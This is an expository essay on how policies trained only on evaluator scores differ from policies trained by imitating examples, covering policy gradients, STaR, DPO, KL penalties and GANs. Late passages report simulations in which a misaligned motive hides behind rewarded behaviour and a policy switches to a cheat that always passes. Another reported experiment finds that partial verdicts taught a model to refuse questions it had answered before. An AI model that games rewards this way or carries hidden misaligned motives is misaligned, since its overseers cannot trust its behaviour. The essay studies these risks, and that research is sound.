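# What Policies Learn from an Evaluator's Verdicts Alone, Compared with Learning from Examples

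## Learning from verdicts and learning from examples

Machine-learning systems that choose actions or write text learn in two main ways. In the first, people supply examples of the task done well, and training makes the system more likely to produce similar outputs. In the second, an evaluator scores the system's own outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without showing the system what it should have produced instead. A chess program that starts from random moves and improves by playing against itself learns in this second way. A chatbot learns first from examples, in a vast amount of human text, and then from scores for its own answers. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that score-based methods take a growing share of the computing power behind the strongest language models, so it matters more than it used to what a system learns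 from scores alone and how it behaves in cases its training never covered.

An early example of learning from verdicts is a tic-tac-toe player that the British researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. It had one matchbox for each position on the board, and each box held coloured beads standing for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play or removed some, depending on the result, but never put in the right move.

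Michie's boxes and beads make up a *policy*, a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions or outputs. A language model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). An *evaluator* is whatever scores the outputs in training, such as a person, a program that checks answers, the result of a game or a second neural network. A *verdict* is the evaluator's score for an output that the policy produced. *Imitation* is training that raises the probability of outputs supplied as examples. People call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when training language models and behaviour cloning when training robots and game players. *Verdict-only training* is any training, or stage of training, in which the policy receives verdicts but no examples to copy.

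Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with verdicts, distinguish the same two kinds of feedback, which they call instructive and evaluative. Instructive feedback, such as a model essay, shows the correct action and is the same whatever the learner did. Evaluative feedback, such as a mark of 62 on an essay, depends entirely on the action taken and does not show whether that action was the best or the worst available. A learner with only evaluative feedback has to experiment, because it can find out about an action only by trying it.

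### The two updates

Training changes a policy's parameters in small steps, and both kinds of training build their steps from the same piece. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y. The gradient of log p(y), written ∇ log p(y), is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Imitation takes an example y* and follows that direction:

step ∝ ∇ log p(y*)

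The basic method for learning from verdicts, the policy gradient, draws an output y from the policy, obtains its score r(y), and multiplies:

step ∝ r(y) × ∇ log p(y)

Averaged over many draws, the second step moves the policy towards a higher expected score. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) identifies two differences between the two rules. Imitation uses outputs from an outside source, while the policy gradient uses the policy's own outputs, which makes it *on-policy*. The policy gradient can also give a bad output a negative weight, which lowers its probability. Negative weights usually arise because the algorithm subtracts an average score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for language models, draws a group of answers to the same question and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. Subtracting the average makes the steps less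 noisy without changing their expected direction.

Suppose, for example, that a policy has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It uses a softmax, so each answer has an adjustable number, called its logit, and a probability proportional to e raised to that number. For an answer y, the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 in the place of y and 0 elsewhere, minus the current probabilities.

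A demonstration of C therefore moves the logits by (0, 0, 1) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9). Suppose instead that an evaluator gives 1 for C and 0 for any other answer. In nine draws out of ten, the policy answers A or B, scores 0, and its logits don't change. In the tenth, it answers C and the logits move by the same amount as they would after a demonstration. The average step is (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), which has the same direction as the demonstration's step and a tenth of its size.

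*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule behind that tenth. Imitation is mathematically the same as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly, multiplied by one over the example's probability (here 1/0.1, or ten). Wu and colleagues regard this multiplier as a defect because it makes the step very large when the policy gives the example a low probability. They cancelled it by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical language model, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 31.6%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary SFT. This suggests that the multiplier matters in practice, though the result concerns only the last stage of that model's training, and the corrected method is still imitation,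 since every output it trains on comes from the dataset.

The same multiplier explains why learning something new from verdicts is so slow. If the policy gives the only right answer a probability of one in a million, a demonstration still produces a step of nearly full size, but a learner that depends on verdicts gets nothing from 999,999 of every million attempts, on average. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses a related argument to explain why developers of language models start with imitation: standard policy-gradient algorithms struggle to improve from a poor starting point when the set of possible actions is large, and in text generation it is enormous.

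If the evaluator gives 1 for B as well as for C, the average reward becomes 0.3. Each answer's average change is its probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which gives −0.21 for A, +0.14 for B and +0.07 for C. B gains twice as much as C despite earning the same reward, because the policy was already twice as likely to draw it. A demonstrator who wanted C would have moved the policy towards C and away from B.

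### What reaches the learner in the main systems

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which makes samples such as pictures, and a discriminator, which judges whether they look real. Only the discriminator receives real pictures, so the generator never has one to copy. But the generator learns from more than a score. Because the discriminator is a neural network, the training program can calculate how the score would change if each pixel of the generated picture changed slightly, and the generator trains on that information. Its update therefore uses more information than a policy gradient update does.

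Self-play agents may or may not start from human examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, began with random play and had no human games, only the rules and the results. Its training still involved a kind of copying, because the program searched ahead from each position and its network learned to reproduce the moves that this search favoured. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, started from human play. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes how the supervised version learned by raising the log-probability of each action in recorded games, and compares this to training a language model. The full AlphaStar then learned from the results of matches.

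Language models learn from verdicts alone only late in training, after a great deal of imitation. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of existing text, which is imitation on a huge scale. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on well-written answers usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a *reward model* to them, a network that outputs a score for any answer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer variant replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and training against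 a checker teaches judgment.

Some developers skip SFT and train a pretrained model directly against a checker. Lambert reports that such models can learn to write out long chains of reasoning. But they still learned to write by imitation during pretraining, and a model with random parameters would hardly ever produce a sentence worth scoring. Pretraining can also take far more compute than reinforcement learning. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours to pretrain the base model for its reasoning model R1, and 147,000 for R1's reinforcement learning.

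| System | Examples that it copies | What it gets from the evaluator | Verdict-only part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN generator | None | Score, and how each part of the sample affects it | All of training |
| Self-play agent that starts from random moves | None from outside | Result of the game | All of training |
| Game agent that starts from human records | Recorded human actions | Result of the game | Last stage |
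| RLHF language model | Existing text, then written answers | Reward model's score for a whole answer | Last stage |
| Language model trained against a checker | Existing text, usually also written answers | Pass or fail | Last stage |

The second column covers only what the policy copies, but examples may still have shaped the evaluator. A discriminator learns from real pictures and a reward model learns from human choices, so some of the information in those data reaches the policy through the evaluator's scores. A game's rules, by contrast, contain no examples of good play.

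### Methods near the line

A verdict concerns the policy's own output and does not show a better one. These two properties usually go together, but some popular training methods have one without the other, or appear to.

The first such method is to train a model on its own approved outputs. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, write out its reasoning for thousands of questions with known answers. They threw away all reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. Each round is ordinary SFT, but dropping the wrong outputs and imitating the right ones is also the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An output with reward 0 contributes nothing to the step, and an output with reward 1 contributes ∇ log p(y),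 which is the imitation step on that output.

The three-answer policy illustrates this equivalence. With B and C both correct, the filter keeps about three draws in ten, two of them B and one C. The average imitation step on the kept draws is (−0.7, +0.47, +0.23), which is the earlier (−0.21, +0.14, +0.07) divided by the acceptance rate of 0.3. But the equivalence holds only one step at a time. If training continues on the same kept draws until the policy matches them, the probabilities end at 0, 2/3 and 1/3, so B stays twice as likely as C. If the policy makes fresh draws after every small step, B's lead over C grows with each step, because B always has the larger share of the draws.

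STaR only approximates the policy gradient, as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge. It mostly uses the model's most probable reasoning instead of sampling at random, and it takes many training steps on each batch, so the later steps use outputs that no longer come from the current policy. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) adds that STaR tends to neglect the hardest questions, because its objective, the average success rate, gives little weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong. A question it never gets right contributes nothing, and Zelikman and colleagues found that the plain loop stalls for this reason. Their remedy was to reveal the correct answer, ask the model for reasoning that leads to it, and train on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This works because the reasoning the model copies now contains some information about the right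 answer, which means the model is no longer learning from verdicts alone.

Zelikman and colleagues also used one set of questions in both ways. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-J to output the listed answers directly, which is imitation. For the other copy, they used the answer key mainly to check reasoning that the model had written. The second copy scored 72.5%, which was 12.5 percentage points higher than the first. It also benefited from the hints and from reasoning before it answered, so the gap does not measure the value of verdicts alone. The comparison does show that using a dataset of correct answers does not necessarily make a method imitation. That depends on whether the policy is trained to reproduce the answers or only the evaluator uses them.

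Given this equivalence, several papers have asked whether reinforcement learning on language models is really reinforcement learning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards effectively reduces to weighted supervised learning on good and bad responses. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar simplification, training a model by plain SFT on those of its own answers that are both correct and short enough. Conversely, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that imitating a filtered dataset maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse.

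The algebra in these papers is sound, and it shows that the two kinds of training use the same mechanism. They can still differ in where the outputs come from. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which every reward is +1 and the data do not depend on the model. When a person selects the best of other people's answers for a training set, they are giving a kind of verdict on work that the policy did not produce. A policy that copies those answers may move towards outputs it would practically never have produced, whereas one that copies its own approved answers can only shift probability among outputs it already produces occasionally.

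Rewarding correct answers with +1 and incorrect ones with −1 produces, on average, exactly twice the step of rewarding them with 1 and 0, because adding a constant to every reward has no effect on the expected step. *SRFT* (2025) splits the policy gradient under the +1/−1 scheme into a part that resembles SFT on correct answers and a part that lowers the probability of incorrect ones, which SFT has no way of doing. But since the expected step differs only in size, negative weights don't separate the two kinds of learning more sharply than 0/1 rewards do. Shenfeld and colleagues found supporting evidence when they trained a three-billion-parameter model, already pretrained and instruction-tuned, on science questions, using either its own outputs or outside ones, each with and without negative examples. Negative examples made little difference. For the same gain in accuracy, both methods that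 used the model's own outputs left it closer to where it had started, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, but it supports distinguishing the two kinds of learning by the source of the outputs.

Preference pairs are harder to place. In direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives, the training data consist of a better and a worse answer to the same question, and the policy trains on the pairs with no reward model in between. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same optimization problem as RLHF with fewer moving parts. What the learner receives is nevertheless different. One relative, SimPO, appears in the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues with the loss

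−log σ(log p(better) − log p(worse) − 1)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Give the three-answer policy a pair in which C beats B, and the logits move by (0, −0.84, +0.84). The logit of A, the policy's favourite, stays exactly where it was, because the pair contains no information about A.

Whether training on a ranked pair of answers counts as learning from verdicts depends on where the answers came from. If the policy has just produced both and an evaluator ranked them, the ranking is a verdict, though a relative one. If they come from a stored dataset, the better answer is an example for the policy to imitate, and the worse one is an example to avoid. Shenfeld and colleagues used pairs from outside sources, and their SimPO runs resembled SFT.

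In on-policy distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, grades the outputs of a weaker one, the student, by supplying the probability it would have given each token. In a common form, the student's reward for an output is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The student's average step is then (−0.54, +0.23, +0.31). If it had copied samples from the teacher instead, the average step would have been (−0.6, 0, +0.6), with no change to B because both models already give it the same probability.

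In on-policy distillation, a teacher that scores only the tokens the student chose is giving verdicts, though unusually detailed ones, with a score for every token instead of one for the whole answer. Many implementations also pass on the teacher's full distribution over possible next tokens. This feedback is instructive because it shows what would have been better, even though the student wrote the text. The extra detail probably explains much of the method's efficiency. Verma cites a report from the Qwen team that on-policy distillation reached a frontier mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning needed.

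## What a verdict settles and what it leaves open

Most verdicts are far coarser than a teacher's token-by-token scores. Information theory can be used to measure how much a policy can learn from a single verdict.

### How much information a verdict carries

Learning that something has happened gives −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability it had beforehand. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit, and an event that had a 1% chance is worth 6.6. The essay *bits per sample* applies this measure to the two kinds of training. If a question has one right answer, and the policy gives it probability p, a demonstration supplies −log₂ p bits. A pass/fail verdict on the policy's own attempt supplies, on average, at most

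H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When 1% of attempts pass, a pass gives 6.6 bits of information, while a failure gives only 0.014 bits because failure was already likely. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt, roughly an eightieth of what the demonstration gives every time.

| Chance that the policy answers correctly | Bits from a demonstration | Average bits from a pass/fail verdict, at most |
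|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Verdicts are most informative at a pass rate of 50%. Self-play works well partly because an opponent of equal strength keeps the learner near that rate. Above 50%, a verdict carries more information than a demonstration, since the policy already produces the right answer more often than not and gains little from seeing it again.

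The gap widens when answers are long. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of human text gives a language model about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem may be more than 10,000 tokens long, and the verdict on it provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token.

Two experiments suggest that the amount of information a policy learns from verdicts is small. Both used variants of LoRA, a method that freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of added parameters. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits of verdicts. The smallest standard LoRA for the model used has three million parameters, and it learned from verdicts as well as the full model did. In *Learning to Reason in 13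 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Verdicts raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the bits describe. A worked solution contains many bits about wording, order and layout, and nothing in it marks which features make the answer right, so a model that imitates it has to store them all. Over many attempts, training on verdicts reinforces the features that correlate with passing, while the effects of the others cancel out. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it covers only the last stage of training, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.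 *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, draws the same contrast but adds that a few relevant bits are enough when the starting model is already close to the desired behaviour, and can't teach it a language from scratch.

The number of bits in a verdict therefore limits how much it can specify, but not how much performance can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best of several trained models. A choice among eight models conveys at most three bits, yet a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one.

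More detailed feedback can carry more information. A mark from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, though a policy may not be able to use them all. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a plain pass or fail with the fraction of tests that a program passes. Using the fraction made early learning faster, but the final models solved nearly the same problems. Written feedback helped more in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). Their model reread its own program together with the error messages, then trained towards the token probabilities it gave after seeing them. It solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Error messages explain what went wrong, so this feedback is partly instructive.

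The gradient that a GAN generator receives is even more detailed. For a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, it contains 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value.

### Only what the policy produces gets a verdict

If a policy passes 1% of the time and makes eight attempts at each question, all eight fail for 92% of questions. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so these groups produce no update, and the policy learns only from the remaining 8% of questions. Its progress therefore depends on exploration, or how it comes to try different outputs, because the evaluator judges only the outputs it tries.

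Language models rely mostly on pretraining for exploration. The essay on information-theoretic inefficiency describes how developers now add "mid-training" on text that resembles the target tasks, so that the model passes often enough for verdicts to be useful. An agent that starts from random moves must find everything by trial, which is a large part of why it needs so many games.

Despite this dependence, a policy can learn to produce whole answers that it could not produce before. *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, an online discussion of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to language models, includes the example of a model that has a 50% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts, but it would complete a five-step task once in 32 attempts, often enough to learn from. If training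 on short tasks raised its success rate at each step to 95%, it would complete the long task 36% of the time. A sceptic in the discussion replies that such gains soon reach a ceiling, because training only makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Both sides assume that the model can already perform each individual step.

Exploration also affects which of several successful methods a policy learns. *bits per sample* suggests that this may be why some models win programming contests yet leave obvious bugs in ordinary code. During training, a model often tries matching a type of problem to a familiar routine, and those attempts pass. It rarely tries a more careful general method, so training has little chance to reinforce it. This explanation is conjecture, but the same thing could happen wherever two methods earn the same score.

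### Rewards that look the same in training

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much about a reward function remains unknown even with unlimited data. The paper calls a reward function partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of candidates rather than a single one. An observer who knows the exact total score of every possible episode still learns nothing about the rewards for transitions that can never occur. The observer also can't tell how each total divides among the steps, because adding a bonus for reaching a checkpoint and an equal penalty for leaving it changes no total.

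Such differences are harmless while the environment stays the same, since the same behaviour scores best under all the candidates, but they can matter in a new environment. For example, a robot's push might open a left door half the time and a right door otherwise. One evaluator gives 1 point for either door, and another gives 10 for the left and −8 for the right. A push earns 1 point on average from both, so both train the same policy on average. In a building where the push always opens the right door, the first evaluator would still give 1 point, but the second would give −8. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, for any chosen value, some reward function matches the true one's average rewards in training and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action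 leads, as in the door example.

Exact scores for single episodes would distinguish these two evaluators, but the trained policy would not, because it reflects only the averages. Demonstrations have the same limitation. When an expert pushes the button, we learn that pushing is worthwhile on average, but not which door makes it worthwhile.

Reward models face a further ambiguity because they learn from comparisons. A judge who always picks the better answer reveals the order of the answers but not how far apart they are. A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more if the mistakes become more frequent as the answers get closer in quality, because the error rate then measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues note that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of the mistakes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains that when nobody knows that pattern, an even split between two answers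 may mean that they are equally good or that the judges paid little attention.

### The optimum when training has a KL penalty

The simplest ambiguity arises when two outputs get the same score. What training does with them can be worked out exactly for a common form of RLHF, in which developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Write p0(x) for the probability that the starting policy gives to output x, π(x) for the trained policy's probability, r(x) for the reward and b for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

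J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − b Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p0(x))

where the second sum is the KL divergence of π from p0. Since r(x) equals b log exp(r(x)/b), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −b Σ π(x) log( π(x) / [p0(x) exp(r(x)/b)] )

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and define p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z. Then

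J(π) = b log Z − b KL(π‖p*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is p*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r(x)/b) as the evidence.

Take the three-answer policy again, with starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C, rewards of 0, 1 and 1, and b = 0.5. The factor exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, so the weights are 0.7, 1.48 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. B is still twice as likely as C. In general,

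p*(B)/p*(C) = [p0(B)/p0(C)] × exp((r(B) − r(C))/b)

and equal rewards make the last factor 1. The verdicts moved probability away from A, and the starting policy alone decided how B and C would share it. A weaker penalty removes more of A's probability but leaves the two-to-one ratio alone. As b approaches zero, the optimum approaches 0, 2/3 and 1/3, which is also where the policy ended up after copying a fixed batch of its own approved answers.

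The formula multiplies p0(x) by a positive number, so an output that the starting policy could never produce stays impossible, and every other output keeps some probability. In practice, the second property is weak protection against collapse onto a few outputs, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as a guarantee. A small difference in reward can overwhelm the prior. If C's reward were 1.1 instead of 1 and b were 0.05, C would go from half as likely as B to nearly four times as likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that reversing the KL penalty doesn't prevent concentration either. Once the gap in reward is large enough compared with b, nearly all the probability still goes to the best-scoring strategy.

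### Why imitation spreads and verdicts concentrate

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the two kinds of training use opposite orders. Imitation minimizes KL(q‖π), where q is the distribution of the examples and π is the policy. It is the average of log(q(x)/π(x)) over the examples, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability for any example approaches zero. An imitator must therefore give some probability to every kind of output in its data. This behaviour is called mode-covering (a mode is a peak of a distribution). If half the examples are B and half are C, the best imitator gives each a probability of one half.

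Training with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π‖p*), an average over the policy's own outputs. Under this objective, a policy can leave out a good output and still come close to the best value. With b = 0.1 in the three-answer example, a policy that always answers B achieves 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the best possible policy. This order of the divergence is called mode-seeking, because a policy can score well while covering only one peak. If the policy can represent p* and training runs to the end, it will still match p* exactly, so the order matters most when training stops early or the network cannot fit every peak.

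Without any penalty, the objective itself favors putting all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the effect to the policy drawing likely outputs more often and so reinforcing them more often. They propose dividing each output's reward by the output's probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Three outputs with rewards of 0, 1 and 1 would then have probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

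This correction is the same multiplier, one over the probability, that Wu and colleagues found in imitation and removed. With it, the average policy-gradient step becomes the step for imitating a set of examples in which each output appears in proportion to its reward. The policy still has to find those outputs itself. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which also reports that training against checkers reduces the variety of a model's solutions, points out that mode-covering training towards p* would need samples from p*, which nobody has. Its method approximates such samples within each group of answers that the policy produces.

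### What the starting policy fills in

Many developers train against a checker with no KL penalty, as Morris and colleagues did in their 13-parameter runs. Without the penalty, equal scores no longer preserve the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. In the three-answer policy, B gains more than C at every step because it is the likelier answer. If the policy takes very small average steps until A has fallen to 0.07, B rises to 0.80 and C to only 0.13. When A reaches 0.01, B is at 0.92 and C at 0.07. B's lead over C has then grown from 2:1 to 13:1, although no verdict favoured B over C.

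*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the lead grows in this way between any two equally good options, as long as some other option is worse. The research group Geodesic simulated the same process with random draws. When two equally good actions started out equally likely, luck in the first few draws often decided which one won. Small batches and large steps made the outcome more variable.

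Geodesic then replaced the actions with internal motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one, such as a wish for reward itself, produced the same actions in training but different ones in new situations. Runs with different starting shares of the two motives had identical training curves, but the motive with the larger starting share came to dominate. Only runs that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in the new situations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should try to influence which motives a model has while it explores, since many motives can lead to the same rewarded action. The essay acknowledges that its assumptions are untested, including that motives affect generalization at all.

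These simplified models have one task, a handful of fixed options and a separate adjustable number for each option, whereas a language model's outputs all share the same parameters. Training on varied tasks might also separate motives that a single task cannot. Geodesic states that the simulations do not prove that language models behave this way. The starting policy also determines the final outcome only where scores are equal. In another simulation, an honest method solved 80% of tasks and a cheat always passed. A policy that started out rarely cheating learned the honest method first, but switched to the cheat with enough further training.

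Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on a real network, Gemma 3 1B, by building the starting policy themselves. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 transcripts so that it answered about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse, although the questions were the same under both labels. The last stage of training used verdicts on A questions only. Afterwards, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. No verdict had penalized a correct answer to a B question, but the model learned to refuse them because the fine-tuning had tied refusing B questions to answering A questions correctly.

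The pattern held for other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and in a version with 20 characters instead of two. It shows that verdicts covering only part of a package of behaviour can select the whole package. But the researchers planted these packages deliberately, and it is not known how often pretraining binds behaviours together this tightly.

The learning process, as well as the starting policy, can shape the behavior that verdicts leave open. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent from scratch, with verdicts alone, to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left at random, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and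 only later to go straight to the cheese. Their theory predicts this progression from simple policies that score badly to complex ones that score well, but it describes an idealized learner, and exactly how that learner relates to ordinary training is an open problem. If training had ended at the second stage, the agent would have scored fairly well while still walking to the corner, a habit that came from neither its starting policy nor any preference for corners in the evaluator.

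## What a GAN generator learns from its discriminator

In a GAN, the evaluator learns alongside the policy, whereas in most of the examples so far it stays fixed. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. An ordinary GAN generator starts from random parameters and trains only against its discriminator, so findings about it apply to all of its training, not just a final stage.

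### The training game

The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture x and outputs the probability that it is real. The two networks compete over the value

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real pictures and the second over generated ones. The discriminator's training raises V and the generator's training lowers it. They take turns, and in the original experiments each made one small step at a time.

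The best discriminator against a given generator has a simple form. Suppose a picture has probability p_data among real pictures and p_g among generated ones. If the discriminator gives it the score y, it contributes p_data log y + p_g log(1 − y) to V. This is largest when p_data/y = p_g/(1 − y), so the best score is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

A picture that is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output should score 0.75. Putting D* back into V gives

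V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The JSD, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their equal mixture. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the distribution of real pictures exactly, as a perfect imitator would, and the discriminator's best output is then 1/2 for every picture.

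Short of that ideal, the two objectives penalize omissions very differently. Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a generator makes perfect cats but no dogs. An imitator with this output would have infinite loss because it gives the dogs no probability. The GAN's value would be −0.96, which is more than two thirds of the way from 0, the value for a generator whose pictures are all easy to recognize as fake, to the optimum of −1.39.

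The proof assumes that the generator and discriminator can each be any function. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) repeats this condition for convergence. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover real networks, which can change only through a limited set of parameters.

### A gradient compared with a bare score

The discriminator's gradient, ∇x D(x), concerns the colour values of the generated picture. The training program uses the chain rule of calculus to turn it into a gradient for the generator's parameters θ:

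∇θ D(G(z)) = J^T ∇x D(x), at x = G(z)

where J is the table of how each colour value would change with each parameter. A bare score of 0.3 would not show whether the sky should be lighter or darker. To recover the discriminator's gradient from bare scores, one could nudge each colour value in turn and score the result, which would take 12,288 extra verdicts for a single picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

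This information still covers only small changes to pictures the generator already makes. The ideal discriminator in the example above scores cats 1/3 and dogs 1, but the generator can use this difference only if the score rises along some path of intermediate pictures. The gradient can also favour changes that raise the score without making the picture more realistic, much as tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier.

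Early in training, the gradient can be too weak to use. When the discriminator is confident that a picture is fake, log(1 − D) hardly changes. Its gradient with respect to the discriminator's final logit has size D, which is 0.01 for a picture that scores 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which gives a gradient of size 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same picture. They also pointed out that the method needs outputs that can change by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. Words can't change this way, so a text generator can't use this gradient directly.

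### Mode collapse and the limits of a discriminator

If the discriminator stopped learning, the generator could do best by always producing the one picture with the highest score, just as a policy without a KL penalty concentrates on its best-scoring outputs. Continuing to train the discriminator counteracts this. Suppose a picture makes up 0.1% of the data and the generator starts to produce it half the time. The ideal score for that picture falls to 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002, which strongly pushes the generator toward other pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator would make it turn many values of z into the same picture, a failure now known as mode collapse.

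Keeping the discriminator up to date does not fully solve the problem, because a discriminator of limited size can't detect every lack of variety. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), Arora, Ge and colleagues proved that a generator with only about p log p / ε² different pictures can fool every discriminator with p parameters to within ε. In the simplest version of the game, this means that every such discriminator's average scores for real and generated pictures differ by at most ε.

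The proof is a counting argument about a generator that produces only m randomly drawn real pictures, each equally often. For any one discriminator chosen before the draw, the chance that its average score on these pictures differs by more than ε from its average on all real pictures shrinks exponentially in mε². There are infinitely many possible discriminators, but similar parameters give similar scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of roughly (p/ε)^p discriminators, where p is the number of parameters. The chance that the averages differ by more than ε for any discriminator in the grid is at most the size of the grid times the chance for a single one. This bound becomes small once m exceeds p log(p/ε)/ε², up to constants. Giving the discriminator more training pictures doesn't help it detect the generator's lack of variety, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

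For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.4 billion pictures if the constants are ignored. That is tiny compared with the number of possible face pictures, but larger than the training sets of the time. The theorem therefore shows that the objective permits low variety, but not that real training produces it.

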